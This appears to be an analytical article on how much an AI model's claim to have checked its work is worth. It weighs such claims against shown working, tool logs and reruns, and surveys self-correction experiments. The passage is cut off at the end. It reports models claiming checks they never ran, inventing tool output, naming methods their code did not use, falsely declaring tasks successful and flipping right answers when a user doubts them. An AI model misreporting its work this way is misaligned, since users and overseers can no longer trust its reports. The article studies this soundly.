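# What an AI Model's Claim to Have Checked Its Answer Is Worth, and What Shown Working and Tool Output Add

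## What a model may mean when it says it has checked

A verification claim is a statement by an AI model that it has checked, tested or confirmed something. Such claims accompany arithmetic ("I double-checked this"), software ("all tests pass") and summaries of documents ("I have read every file"). A language model may make one after a real check, a poor one or none at all, and a reader can't tell which from the wording. The reader therefore can't assume, as they would with a colleague, that the claim reports something the model remembers doing. How much the reader can conclude depends largely on what accompanies the claim and on how the software around the model works.

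### How a model writes and how it acts

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to estimate which token (a word or a fragment of one) is likely to come next in any passage. To answer a question, the model computes those likelihoods from the whole conversation so far, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces the sentence "I double-checked this" in the same way. People who write up solutions often put such a sentence after the result, so it is a likely continuation once a result has appeared, and the procedure does not require a check first.

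Something resembling a check may be possible inside a model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers followed some of the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. They found that it chose a rhyme word before writing the line that led up to it. They also found that its account of its own computation could be wrong. It added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other finding the last digit, but when the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. On a harder task, finding the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. Their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so this doesn't prove that no calculation took place,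 and Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model. Still, a model can evidently describe a calculation it has not done.

Many current models write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. In a 2026 blog post, the software developer Armin Ronacher remarked that traces are ordinary text, though the industry has made them sound exotic. The model writes its thinking into a scratchpad before the final answer, he wrote, and a parser routes that part into a separate stream. A trace matters for checking because everything in it becomes input for the tokens that follow. If the model multiplies two numbers a second time in the trace, it has really rechecked the calculation and can use the second result in its answer, whereas writing only that it ought to think again adds no new result. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a study of rechecks in traces, makes a similar distinction. It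 tells annotators to count a sentence that redoes an earlier calculation, or sets out to, and to exclude "Let me think again."

A model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works*. To run a program or open a file, it needs to make a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool (such as a calculator or a command line) and gives the inputs for it. Other software carries out the request and puts the result, called the tool output, back into the conversation. Developers call the software around the model that does this the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the relation as agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where LLM stands for large language model. An agent is therefore a model that uses a harness to act through tools over many steps.

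Because the harness relays all this traffic, it can also keep a log of the agent's tool calls and their results. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) lists what a complete record of a run contains: prompts, model outputs, tool calls with their inputs, returned results, errors, retries, human interventions and the files the run produced. Developers also call such a record a transcript, a trajectory or, confusingly, a trace. Unlike the reasoning trace, which the model writes, the log is written by the harness and contains both the model's words and tool outputs that do not come from the model.

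### Five things a reader may be given

Suppose a reader asks a model for 347 × 286. The product is 99,242, but the model answers 99,142, which is 100 too low. It may support its answer with a bare claim that it checked, a claim backed by reasoning the reader cannot see, working shown on the page, a tool call with its recorded output, or something the reader can rerun.

The bare claim would be "347 × 286 = 99,142. I double-checked this." Nothing in that message can expose the error, and common-sense checks don't catch it either. Rounding 347 up to 350 gives 100,100, which is close enough to raise no suspicion, and the last digit is 2, as it should be (7 × 6 = 42). A user of an online forum described a similar conversation. A model gave a wrong mean for five numbers, and when the user asked for a recheck, it replied that it had rechecked and that the figure was correct. The mistake came out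 only when the user asked for the steps of the recomputation. This is one person's account of one conversation, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

A real check may lie behind the claim when the model has done reasoning that the reader cannot see. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide for developers, says that users see only summaries of the reasoning of models such as o3 and o4-mini, which the company attributes to safety. In the hidden trace, the model may have multiplied twice, and may even have got 99,242 the second time but kept the first figure. Someone with access to the full trace could find that out, but the reader has only the answer, the claim and perhaps a line of summary about verifying the product. Hidden reasoning can make an answer more likely to be right, but the reader cannot inspect it and has to rely on how well the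 model has done on similar questions.

Now suppose the model shows its working. It splits 286 into 200, 80 and 6 and prints the three partial products, 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082. It adds the first two to get 97,060, then adds 2,082 to get 99,142. A reader with a pencil can find the error in under a minute, since 69,400 and 27,760 make 97,160. The working doesn't have to be a true account of how the model got its answer. Even if the model had the figure first and wrote the steps afterwards, the reader can still check whether each step is right. If the model also invents a check, claiming that 99,142 ÷ 286 = 347 confirms the result, the reader can do the division and get about 346.65.

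Outside arithmetic, shown working is often less complete, and the reader has to notice the gaps. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined published answers from earlier tests of models on atmospheric science. One question asked how accurate a certain numerical method is, which requires a Taylor expansion (rewriting a function as a sum of simpler terms) and cancelling some terms. GPT-4o stated that it had done the expansion and collected the error terms, but the argument it printed was a rule of thumb that a method using more neighbouring points should be more accurate. The argument has none of the coefficients an expansion would produce, but a reader who doesn't know to look for them will probably find the answer well supported.

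With a tool call, the calculation happens outside the model. The model requests 347 × 286 from a calculator, the calculator returns 99,242, and the harness records both in the log. If the model's message still has 99,142, anyone who compares it with the log will see the discrepancy. But the result is not the only thing that can be wrong. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes an agent that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. Its user trusts that the agent called the mail service, that the service returned three messages, and that the messages are about the deadline, and any one of these can be false while the others are true. In the multiplication, the request itself may be wrong. A model that types 268 instead of 286 gets back 92,996, the correct product for the wrong input. A reader will find this error in the log only by checking the input as well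 as the output.

Recorded code can also show that a model used a different method from the one it named. Ran and colleagues required models to write programs for their answers. One problem, about how emissions spread through the air, specified a particular published set of coefficients. Strong models, including GPT-5.5, claimed to have used that set, and nothing in their prose gave a reader reason to doubt it, but their code used a different one.

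All of this assumes that the output came from the harness. A model can write a command and a plausible result as easily as it writes any other text. Some harness designs make this more likely. In one common design, the model and the harness take turns adding to a single stream of text, and a model that fails to stop after its request may go on to write the result as well. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes a related fault. The harness in those tests ended a run as soon as the model's text contained a final answer. Models often wrote the request and the final answer together, so the harness never carried out the request, and the answer stated a result that the model's text had only predicted. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which one commercial model's tool never ran.

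In Gurram's main comparison, between zero and 42.5 percent of runs, depending on the model, ended with a report of tool results when no tool had run. Those figures are minimums because the counting rule missed some cases, but they come from older models using simulated tools and are a poor guide to current products. They also depend on the harness as much as on the model. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, made tool calls in 61 percent of runs in this harness and in 93.5 percent under a different interface. Fully invented runs look rarer in stronger models. Ran and colleagues confirmed ten, all from smaller models, though their scan searched only for certain wordings in the responses. Real and invented output can look identical on the screen, so a reader can check whether a block of output appears in the log or only in the model's message.

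The log is better evidence than the model's message, but it too has only one source, the harness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared harness logs with a second record kept outside the harness. Of 365 unaltered logs, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from one widely used harness, SWE-agent. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Every entry in such a log was true, but the log omitted something the model had done. This hardly matters for the multiplication, because the calculator's output is either in the log or not. It would matter to someone who wanted to be sure that a model had not tried something else first.

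A reader can check the calculation without trusting the model or the harness's record by entering 347 × 286 into a separate calculator, which gives 99,242. This works only if the reader starts from the original question. Rerunning a script from the model that contains 268 instead of 286 produces 92,996 again, and that agreement is no evidence about 347 × 286. When the task was to do something in the world, the closest equivalent to a rerun is to look at the result directly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A reservation takes a moment to look up, but a week of data analysis takes much longer to repeat, and a web page that has changed since the agent read it may be impossible to check this way.

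### Three questions inside "I checked"

When a model says "I checked," people tend to assume that a check took place, that it could have found an error, and that the answer is right. Establishing one of these does not establish the others.

A model may give 99,142 as the product of 347 and 286 and really check it by rounding and by looking at the last digit. Its claim to have checked is then true, and both checks pass, but the answer is wrong because neither check can detect an error of a hundred. Casting out nines, a test bookkeepers used, would have caught it. The test replaces each number by its remainder on division by nine. The remainders for 347 and 286 are 5 and 7, and their product is 35, which leaves 8, so the right answer must also leave 8. The correct product, 99,242, does, while 99,142 leaves 7. But the same test passes 99,422, where two digits have changed places, because the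 difference from the true product is a multiple of nine. Whether a check could have found the error therefore depends on which error it was, and a model that writes only "I checked" has not identified the check it used.

A claim can fail on more than one of these questions at once. In another answer that Ran and colleagues discuss, QwQ-32B claimed to have verified a numerical method by trying it on a quadratic function. It reported no such computation, so the check may never have happened. Even if it did, it could not have established the conclusion the model drew. A claim to have checked can also be false when the answer is correct, as when a model gives the right product, 99,242, and adds that it double-checked when it did not.

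A log is mainly evidence of whether a check took place. Working on the page, or the input to a tool call, lets a reader judge whether the check could have found the error. A rerun tests whether the answer is right, but if the answer holds up, the reader still doesn't know whether the model checked anything. That matters little to someone who only needs the answer, but it matters to someone who has to decide whether to believe the model's next claim, because a model that falsely claims to have checked a right answer may do the same with answers that nobody will rerun. A bare claim doesn't establish that a check took place, that it could have found the error, or that the answer is right, though it can still raise the probability that the answer is right if models write it more often beside right answers than beside wrong ones.

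## How much a claim of checking can shift the odds

How much a claim of checking raises the probability that an answer is right depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the claim appears with right answers divided by the rate at which it appears with wrong ones. If a model adds "I double-checked this" to 90 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones, the ratio is 3. If it adds the sentence to 90 percent of both, the ratio is 1 and the sentence is no evidence. The ratio falls below 1 if the model adds the sentence more often to wrong answers, which might happen if it mentions checking mainly on hard questions, where it errs more. Seeing the sentence should then lower a reader's confidence.

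To use the ratio, a reader needs a prior, which is an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right before considering the claim. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. A prior of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, and a ratio of 3 raises them to 12 to 1, or about 92 percent. With the same ratio, an answer that starts at 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) reaches only about 43 percent.

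### What sets the ratio

A claim of checking can mislead because the model skipped the check or because the check missed the error. To see how the two combine, let c be the share of answers the model really checks, and m the miss rate, the share of wrong answers the check lets through. Assume the check never flags a right answer, and the model writes "checked" unless it finds a fault.

Beside a right answer the claim then always appears, because there is no fault to find. Beside a wrong answer it appears if the model skipped the check, which happens with probability 1 − c, or if it checked and missed the error, which happens with probability c × m. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

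likelihood ratio = 1 / (cm + 1 − c).

Casting out nines, the bookkeepers' remainder test, gives some idea of the sizes involved. It passes a wrong product only when the error is a multiple of nine. About one error in nine is, if errors are of random size, so m is 1/9. For a product like 347 × 286 = 99,242, with a prior of 80 percent, the formula gives:

| Share of answers really checked (c) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the answer is right |
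|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | 80% |

The second row is easier to follow as a count. Out of 1,000 products, 800 are right, and all of them carry the claim. The model checks 180 of the 200 wrong ones, finds a fault in 160 and passes 20. It skips the other 20 but claims to have checked them. So 840 answers carry the claim, and 800 of those, or 95 percent, are right. Half of the 40 wrong answers that carry the claim come from the tenth of the checks that the model skipped.

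Skipped checks also limit the ratio, however good the check is. With a perfect check (m = 0), the ratio is 1 / (1 − c), which is only 2 for a model that skips half its checks and 10 for one that skips a tenth. To reach 100, the model would have to check at least 99 of every 100 answers. If a reader suspects that a model sometimes claims checks it has not done, learning that its checking method is excellent should therefore reassure them little.

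The assumption about false alarms matters less. If the check wrongly flags a tenth of right answers, a model that always checks has a ratio of 8.1 instead of 9. It matters much more that the model withholds the claim when it finds a fault. If it writes "checked" whatever the result, the ratio is 1, even though every check was real. In practice, a model that finds a fault will often revise the answer, and experiments are needed to determine whether that makes its answers more accurate.

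### Errors that a check cannot catch

The miss rate of one in nine is an average over errors of random size, but real slips are not random. Casting out nines always catches a dropped carry of 1, as in 99,142, but never catches two swapped digits, as in 99,422. For swaps, m is 1, so the formula gives a ratio of 1 whatever the value of c. Even if a model casts out nines on every product and reports this truthfully, the report gives the reader no evidence against a swap.

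If half of a model's wrong answers are swaps and the rest are random, the average miss rate is 5/9. The ratio for a model that always checks is then 1.8, the same as for the model that skipped half its checks, so a reader who has only the claim can't tell the two models apart.

The relevant miss rate is therefore the one for the errors this model actually makes, and it will be high when the cause of an error also affects the check. Suppose the model misreads 286 as 283 and answers 98,201, the correct product of 347 and 283. It then checks the answer by casting out nines, using the number it misread. The two factors leave remainders of 5 and 4, and their product, 20, leaves 2. The answer also leaves 2, so it passes the test. If the model had gone back to the question and used 286, it would have expected a remainder of 8 and found the error.

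A language model that rechecks its work in the same conversation is exposed to this problem, because its first answer is part of the input to the check and both attempts rely on the same training. If it has learned a wrong date or misunderstood which method the question asks for, the second pass may well agree with the first. If 30 percent of a model's wrong answers come from a cause that also keeps its check from catching them, the ratio cannot exceed 3.3, even when the model always checks and catches every other error.

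Repeating the check doesn't help, since casting out nines twice gives the same result twice. "I checked this three times" may be worth no more than "I checked this." A different test, such as casting out elevens, can help a good deal. It works the same way but uses remainders after division by eleven. Since 286 is a multiple of eleven, the product must be one too, but 99,422 leaves a remainder of 4, so this test finds the swap. A random error passes both tests only if it is a multiple of 99, so a model that always runs both has a ratio of about 99 against random errors.

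### When the reader already has the result

A claim adds little once the reader has the result of the check. When the model that checks half its answers works out the same 1,000 products, about 911 answers carry the claim, and 88 percent of those are right. That figure is an average over two groups, which the reader can separate with the log. About 411 of the answers have a passed test in the log, and 400 of these, or 97 percent, are right. The other 500 have no test, and 400 of these are right, the same 80 percent as before the claim.

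Once the reader knows which group an answer belongs to, the sentence "I checked" adds no information, because the model writes it beside every answer in both groups. Multiplying a ratio of 9 for the passed test by 1.8 for the claim would count the same test twice. The claim might still add something if it referred to another check that the log does not cover, but the reader would have only the model's word for that check.

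### Success claims by robot-control agents

Calculating a ratio from real data requires a record of what a model claimed and an independent verdict on whether it was right. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides both for agents that control a simulated two-armed robot. These agents declare that a task succeeded rather than claim to have checked it, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much "I checked" shifts the odds.

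The benchmark has 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks, hanging a mug on a rack and opening a microwave. An agent sees camera images, writes programs that move the arms, and gets back readings on contact and motion. When the task appears complete or impossible to continue, the agent ends the attempt with a call that reports success or failure. A hidden program then determines from the physical outcome whether the attempt succeeded, and the agent never sees the result. Each combination of model and harness made 75 attempts, three at each task.

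Lyu and colleagues give a full breakdown for three combinations of model and harness. GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Claude Opus 5 ran in both Anthropic's Claude Code and a reference harness built for the benchmark. The ratios and the last column are calculated from their counts.

| Model and harness | Claimed success when it had succeeded | Claimed success when it had failed | Likelihood ratio | Success rate, all attempts | Success rate, attempts with a success claim |
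|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 54 of 55 | 3 of 20 (15.0%) | 6.5 | 73% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 36 of 37 | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 2.8 | 49% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 30 of 34 | 11 of 41 (26.8%) | 3.3 | 45% | 73% |

So the claims were modest evidence. Most of the difference between Astra and Opus comes from the failed attempts, where Opus declared success about twice as often as Astra did.

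Some attempts ended without a claim either way because the agent used up its allowance of tool calls or simulated time. This happened in 3, 11 and 18 of the failed attempts, in the order of the table. Counting them as failures without a success claim raises the ratio, though they don't reflect the agents' judgement. Among attempts where the agent gave a verdict, the ratios are about 5.6, 2.1 and 2.0. For Opus, then, a good part of a success claim's value as evidence came from the agent having stopped before its allowance ran out. Leaving out the attempts without a verdict also removes Claude Code's small advantage over the reference harness.

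The counts are also small, so two more false claims from Astra would have lowered its ratio from 6.5 to 3.9. The three attempts at each task started from the same scene, so the 75 attempts are not independent trials. Astra and Opus also ran in different harnesses, which may account for part of the gap between them.

The prior matters as much as the ratio, as Gemini 3.6 Flash's results in the reference harness show. The model succeeded in only 15 of its 75 attempts and wrongly declared success in 19, so its success claims were false more often than they were true. The claims were still evidence of success, because between 34 and 44 percent of the attempts with a success claim had succeeded, compared with 20 percent of all its attempts.

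The benchmark also has a check that, like casting out nines, catches some errors but misses others. The robot's software reports whether a movement finished as commanded, and an agent can take that as confirmation that the step succeeded. But the arm can reach the right place even if the object has slipped from its grip. Across all nine combinations of model and harness, 491 attempts failed. In 122 of those, the arm reached the right region but the agent either did not complete the step or later undid it.

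Success claims in this set-up are probably more informative than a chatbot's "I checked," because the instructions asked for a verdict and the agent could answer "failure" as easily as "success." A model writing up an answer doesn't have to report whether it checked. If it didn't, it can leave the matter out or say that it checked anyway. The false reports by coding agents that researchers have compared with logs are a closer match to a chatbot's claim.

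### Testimony or an instrument reading

Readers seldom have figures like these for the model they are using. But when a colleague says "I checked," we usually take her word for it without asking how often she misses errors. Philosophers call this learning from testimony, and they disagree about whether a machine's statement can also count as testimony.

The philosopher Richard Moran, quoted by Sanford Goldberg, describes testimony as a commitment by the speaker, her "guarantee" that what she says is true. Goldberg (2013), in *"Analytic Social Epistemology" and the Epistemic Significance of Other Minds*, argues that when someone tells you the temperature, you depend on her having picked a good source, read it properly and reported it accurately. She has done part of the work of finding out. A thermometer has no judgement to rely on, so your trust in it is "only as epistemically good as your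 own grounds", such as its track record or what you know about the manufacturer. We also expect speakers to know what they are talking about and hold them responsible when they don't. Goldberg doubts that this expectation rests on evidence about how often people are right.

If "I checked" is treated as an instrument reading, its value as evidence depends only on its likelihood ratio. A reader with no track record to go on and no other reason to trust the claim has no grounds for moving from 80 percent. A fuel gauge is informative because the fuel in the tank moves the needle. Similarly, "I checked" is informative only to the extent that a check and its result determine whether the model writes the sentence, and c stands for that extent.

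In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2023), Ori Freiman, a philosopher of technology, thinks gauges are a poor guide to what people learn from conversational AI. Theories of instrument-based belief, the subject of a 2012 paper by Goldberg, cover beliefs that come from an instrument's read-out. They deal with whether the device and the user's senses are reliable, not with what a sentence says. Theories of testimony do consider the sentence but assume a human speaker. Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for what people learn from machines that use language. His objection has some force for "I checked," because that sentence is a claim about what the model did, and it can be false even when the answer is right. A record of correct answers therefore doesn't show how often the model's claims to have checked are true.

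Jennifer Lackey's work on testimony has been used both for and against the idea that machines can testify. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, report her view that only persons testify, since instruments have no intentions, desires or goals. But she also holds that a testifier need not believe what she says. Her example is a creationist teacher whose pupils learn about evolution from her even though she doesn't believe in it. Zimmerman (2008), reviewing her book *Learning from Words*, explains that what matters is whether the testimony itself is reliable. The philosopher Billy Wheeler asks why a machine could not testify if belief is unnecessary.

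On Lackey's account as it stands, a model's "I checked" is not testimony. But her argument about the teacher does show that a reader can ask whether such statements are reliable without settling whether the model believes them. The teacher's case is easier in that her lessons are reliable because she passes on established knowledge, whereas "I checked" is about the model's own conduct, and its reliability depends on whether something in the model or the harness ties the sentence to a check.

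Freiman and Miller take a middle position. An airport announcement tells passengers the gate whether an employee or a computer speaks it, and they see no good reason to call only the employee's announcement an assertion. They propose the term quasi-testimony for a machine's output in words when its designers have made it resemble human testimony and it conforms to a norm like those that govern human speakers. "I checked" resembles testimony. Whether it meets the second condition depends partly on engineering. It would come much closer if the harness blocked the sentence whenever the log contained no check.

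Some of the differences they listed between people and machines no longer hold. In 2020 they described machine assertion as scripted, tied to one context and incapable of jokes. That description no longer fits language models, and they said that such advances would mean rethinking the notion of machine assertion. They also held that testimony comes from a human with moral worth and a machine's output does not, and better language skills don't remove that difference.

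The dispute matters in practice when a claim turns out to be false. A colleague who falsely said she had checked would have to answer for it, which gives her a reason not to say it. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines cannot be held accountable for their output, and that their "assertions" can justify a belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them. On this view, a model's "I checked" justifies nothing by itself, but it might justify a belief if a developer took responsibility for it, or if an employee passed on the work under her own name.

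It is unclear how far a developer vouches for what its model says. Goldberg (2017), in *Epistemically engineered environments*, allows that people who rely on instruments depend on those who design and make them, and may be entitled to expect certain things of those people. But in an objection that Freiman and Miller credit to Goldberg, a father takes his daughter's temperature and reads 38.2°C. The manufacturer may have vouched for the thermometer in general, but not for that reading. A developer could likewise vouch for a model's overall accuracy without anyone having vouched for the "I checked" beneath a particular answer.

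They reply that people, too, are sometimes responsible only for passing on a message. A policeman on patrol wonders how his wife is, and the question travels through a paperboy and two neighbours. When the paperboy comes back with "She's fine," he is responsible for repeating the message correctly, not for whether she is fine. A model that runs a test suite and reports that all tests pass is in much the same position, and a reader can trace its report back to the tool output. If the model says "I checked" without having used a tool, the reader has no earlier source to consult.

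The instrument view is safer for a reader deciding how much to believe, because the things that make a colleague's word worth taking, such as her memory of doing the check and her reasons not to lie about it, can't be assumed in a model. But while a thermometer's record carries over from one day to the next, a model's may not carry over to a different harness, task or version. In Gurram's tests, changing the interface was enough to make one model call its tools far more often. The relevant track record for "I checked" is therefore that of the same model, in the same harness, on the same kind of question.

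## Experiments that ask a model to recheck and revise its answer

Researchers use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for cases where a model revises its own answer without outside information, such as a test result or a person's correction. In a typical experiment, they record a model's first answer, ask the model to review it in the same conversation, and record its final answer.

### Fix rate and break rate

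The fix rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that a recheck turns into right ones. The break rate, b, is the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones. If a is the share of first answers that are right, then

accuracy after a recheck = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

Rechecking raises a model's accuracy only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a), the odds that an answer was right before the recheck. Here a is the share of answers that were right at first, f is the share of wrong answers the recheck fixes, and b is the share of right answers it breaks. Suppose 800 of a model's 1,000 answers are right and a recheck breaks 5 percent of them, or 40. It must then fix more than 40 of the 200 wrong answers to raise accuracy, so f must exceed 20 percent. If 950 answers are right, the same break rate makes 47 or 48 of them wrong, and there are only 50 wrong answers to fix, so f must exceed 95 percent.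 Rechecking can therefore lower a strong model's accuracy even with the same fix and break rates that raise a weaker model's.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how often 29 openly available models corrected wrong answers and changed right ones to wrong when they reconsidered. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B got 89 percent right at first. When it reconsidered, it corrected 122 wrong answers (35 percent of them) but changed 159 right ones to wrong (5.4 percent). It would have had to correct about 46 percent of its wrong answers to break even. Olmo-3.1-32B corrected only 21 percent, but its accuracy rose 1.7 points because it changed only 1.4 percent of its right answers to wrong. Rechecking lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and 9 of 26 on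 a test of causal reasoning.

### The first experiments and a reply

By 2023, several groups had reported that models improved when they reviewed their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that much of the gain came from the design of those experiments. In two of the earlier studies, the software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as they matched. The model never had to reconsider a right answer, so it had no chance to change one to a wrong answer.

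Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the answer key. The model answered, wrote a criticism of its answer, and answered again with the criticism in view, for up to two rounds. They used GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They ran GPT-3.5 on both full tests (1,319 and 1,221 questions), and for runs without the answer key they used random samples of 200 questions for the other models. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

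| Model | Test | First answer | After one recheck | After two | Rechecks with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

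Without the key, every model in the table lost accuracy. GPT-4's drop from 95.5 to 91.5 percent is only eight questions out of 200, but at that accuracy, a model with a break rate of 5 percent would lose more correct answers than it could gain by fixing every error. The gains with the key are partly luck, because CommonSenseQA questions have five options and a model told that its first choice was wrong has a one in four chance of guessing right next.

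The researchers also found that some earlier gains in a writing task arose because the instruction to review explained the requirements more fully than the original instruction had. When they put the full explanation at the start, first drafts scored 81.8 and reviewed drafts scored 75.1. They then compared two ways of using extra computation on GSM8K, where GPT-3.5 scored 76.7 percent with a single answer. Taking the majority answer from nine separate attempts raised the score to 88.2 percent, while having copies of the model criticise one another's answers, also using nine responses, raised it to 83.0 percent.

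Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the experiments had been unfair tests. They objected to instructions such as "find problems with your answer", which imply that there is a problem. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field, then changed its answer to a tropical forest when given that instruction. When they asked it neutrally to verify whether the response was the most appropriate one, it kept the right answer. They also recommended a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks the most likely next token instead of sampling.

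With both changes, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.92 percent to 76.00 or 76.49 percent, depending on whether it gave its verdict before or after its reasons. These are gains of one and seven questions out of 1,221. In another condition, the model first answered without reasoning, then reasoned during the review. Its score rose from 75.35 to 75.92 percent, the same score it had reached by reasoning before its first answer. The gain seems to have come from reasoning the model had skipped at first, and an initial instruction to reason would have had the same effect.

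The reply shows that a loaded instruction caused much of the drop in accuracy, since GPT-3.5 no longer lost half its score. It is less convincing as evidence that rechecking helps. Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero and tried more neutral wordings, and GPT-4-Turbo still lost between half a point and 9.5 points. All these models are now several generations old, so the results are best read as a record of how earlier models behaved.

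### "Are you sure?"

Many users ask for a recheck by expressing doubt. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how models respond to doubt in 67,640 conversations, using ten models and seven sets of questions with fixed answer options. After the model's first answer, right or wrong, a simulated user challenged it in one of five ways. The models changed 46 percent of their answers on average, and every model became less accurate, with an average loss of 17 points.

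Changing an answer because a user doubts it differs from checking it, since the doubt contains no information about the question. The outcome depended heavily on the user's tone, but it would depend mainly on the problem if the model were rereading it and testing its answer. Models changed 25 percent of their right answers after "Are you sure?" and 54 percent after "I don't think so, are you sure?" Some models also changed their answers mostly in one direction. On a set of yes-or-no legal questions, nearly all of Llama-2-7B's changes went from yes to no, while nearly all of PaLM-Bison's went from no to yes.

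The models changed wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones, so their reactions were weak evidence. After "Are you sure?" they kept about 75 percent of right answers and 64 percent of wrong ones, which gives a kept answer a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favor of being right. If an answer has an 80 percent chance of being right before the challenge, that chance rises to about 83 percent if the model keeps it and falls to about 73 percent if the model abandons it. These are averages over old models and varied tasks, but they suggest that a reader who gets a new answer by expressing doubt shouldn't assume that the model has found a mistake.

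Laban and colleagues trained one small model, Mistral-7B, on invented conversations of this kind, which removed about 60 percent of its loss in accuracy. Wording also had an effect in newer work by Zhang, who gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider the same BoolQ answers. Average accuracy fell under all five. The neutral instruction did the least harm, while more forceful instructions to switch produced more new errors than new corrections.

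A model can also fail in the opposite way, by approving wrong answers along with right ones. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B had to mark each of its 1,319 GSM8K answers KEEP or CHANGE. Only 533 were right. The model wrote KEEP 869 times, and the software assumed KEEP for another 432 replies that gave no clear verdict. The review didn't make any right answer wrong or any wrong answer right. This model's claim to have reviewed an answer and stood by it would have had a likelihood ratio of 1.

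### Repaired formatting

Even a real rise in the score after a recheck may not come from finding errors. Researchers mark thousands of answers with a program that looks for the final answer in the model's text. If the text ends too early or gives the answer in an unexpected format, the program finds nothing and marks the answer wrong. A second attempt that gives the same correct answer in a format the program can read then counts as a correction.

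Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much of the apparent change in accuracy after rechecking comes from answers the program could not read. They split each gain or loss into the part from questions where the program could read both answers and the part from questions where it could read only one. With Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rechecking appeared to raise accuracy by 14.5 points. But the program could not read about a fifth of the first answers, and questions with two readable answers contributed only 0.8 points of the gain.

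The same effect can make rechecking look harmful. Under one set of instructions, Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.8 points on GSM8K, nearly all because its revised answers were unreadable. With clearer instructions and more room to write, it gained 1.0 point, also because of formatting.

An unreadable first answer might also have been wrong, and the model might have corrected it later. To test this, the researchers kept the texts the models had already written and forced each to end in a readable answer. In the eight cases where unreadable answers were common, this typically removed 71 percent of the gap between the apparent gain and the gain on readable answers, so formatting explains most of the gain but perhaps not all of it. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, 5.3 of the 14.5 points remained, which could be real correction or an effect of asking for the answer again.

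With formatting set aside, the larger models in the main experiment (4 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards) changed fewer than 1 percent of their readable answers on most tests. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time and changes 1 percent of its answers, all of them wrong ones. It still keeps 95 percent of its wrong answers, so "I reviewed this and it stands" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. The smallest models changed up to a fifth of their answers, usually for the worse. One exception was TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, where the larger Qwen models made small but real gains of roughly 1 to 5 points.

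Chen and colleagues ran these models without a reasoning trace and told them to keep their reviews short, which may have discouraged a proper recheck. But when they asked one model to rework the problems in full, it showed no gain on readable answers either. A smaller trial with two much larger models, one of 550 billion parameters, also showed no net gain on readable answers, but so many answers were unreadable that the researchers kept the trial separate from their main results.

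Their work is a reason to be cautious about other large gains. The biggest gain Zhang reports on GSM8K is for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy rose from 17 to 43 percent even though it changed 19 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Zhang counted unreadable answers as wrong, so part of that rise may come from repaired formatting.

### Finding an error and repairing it

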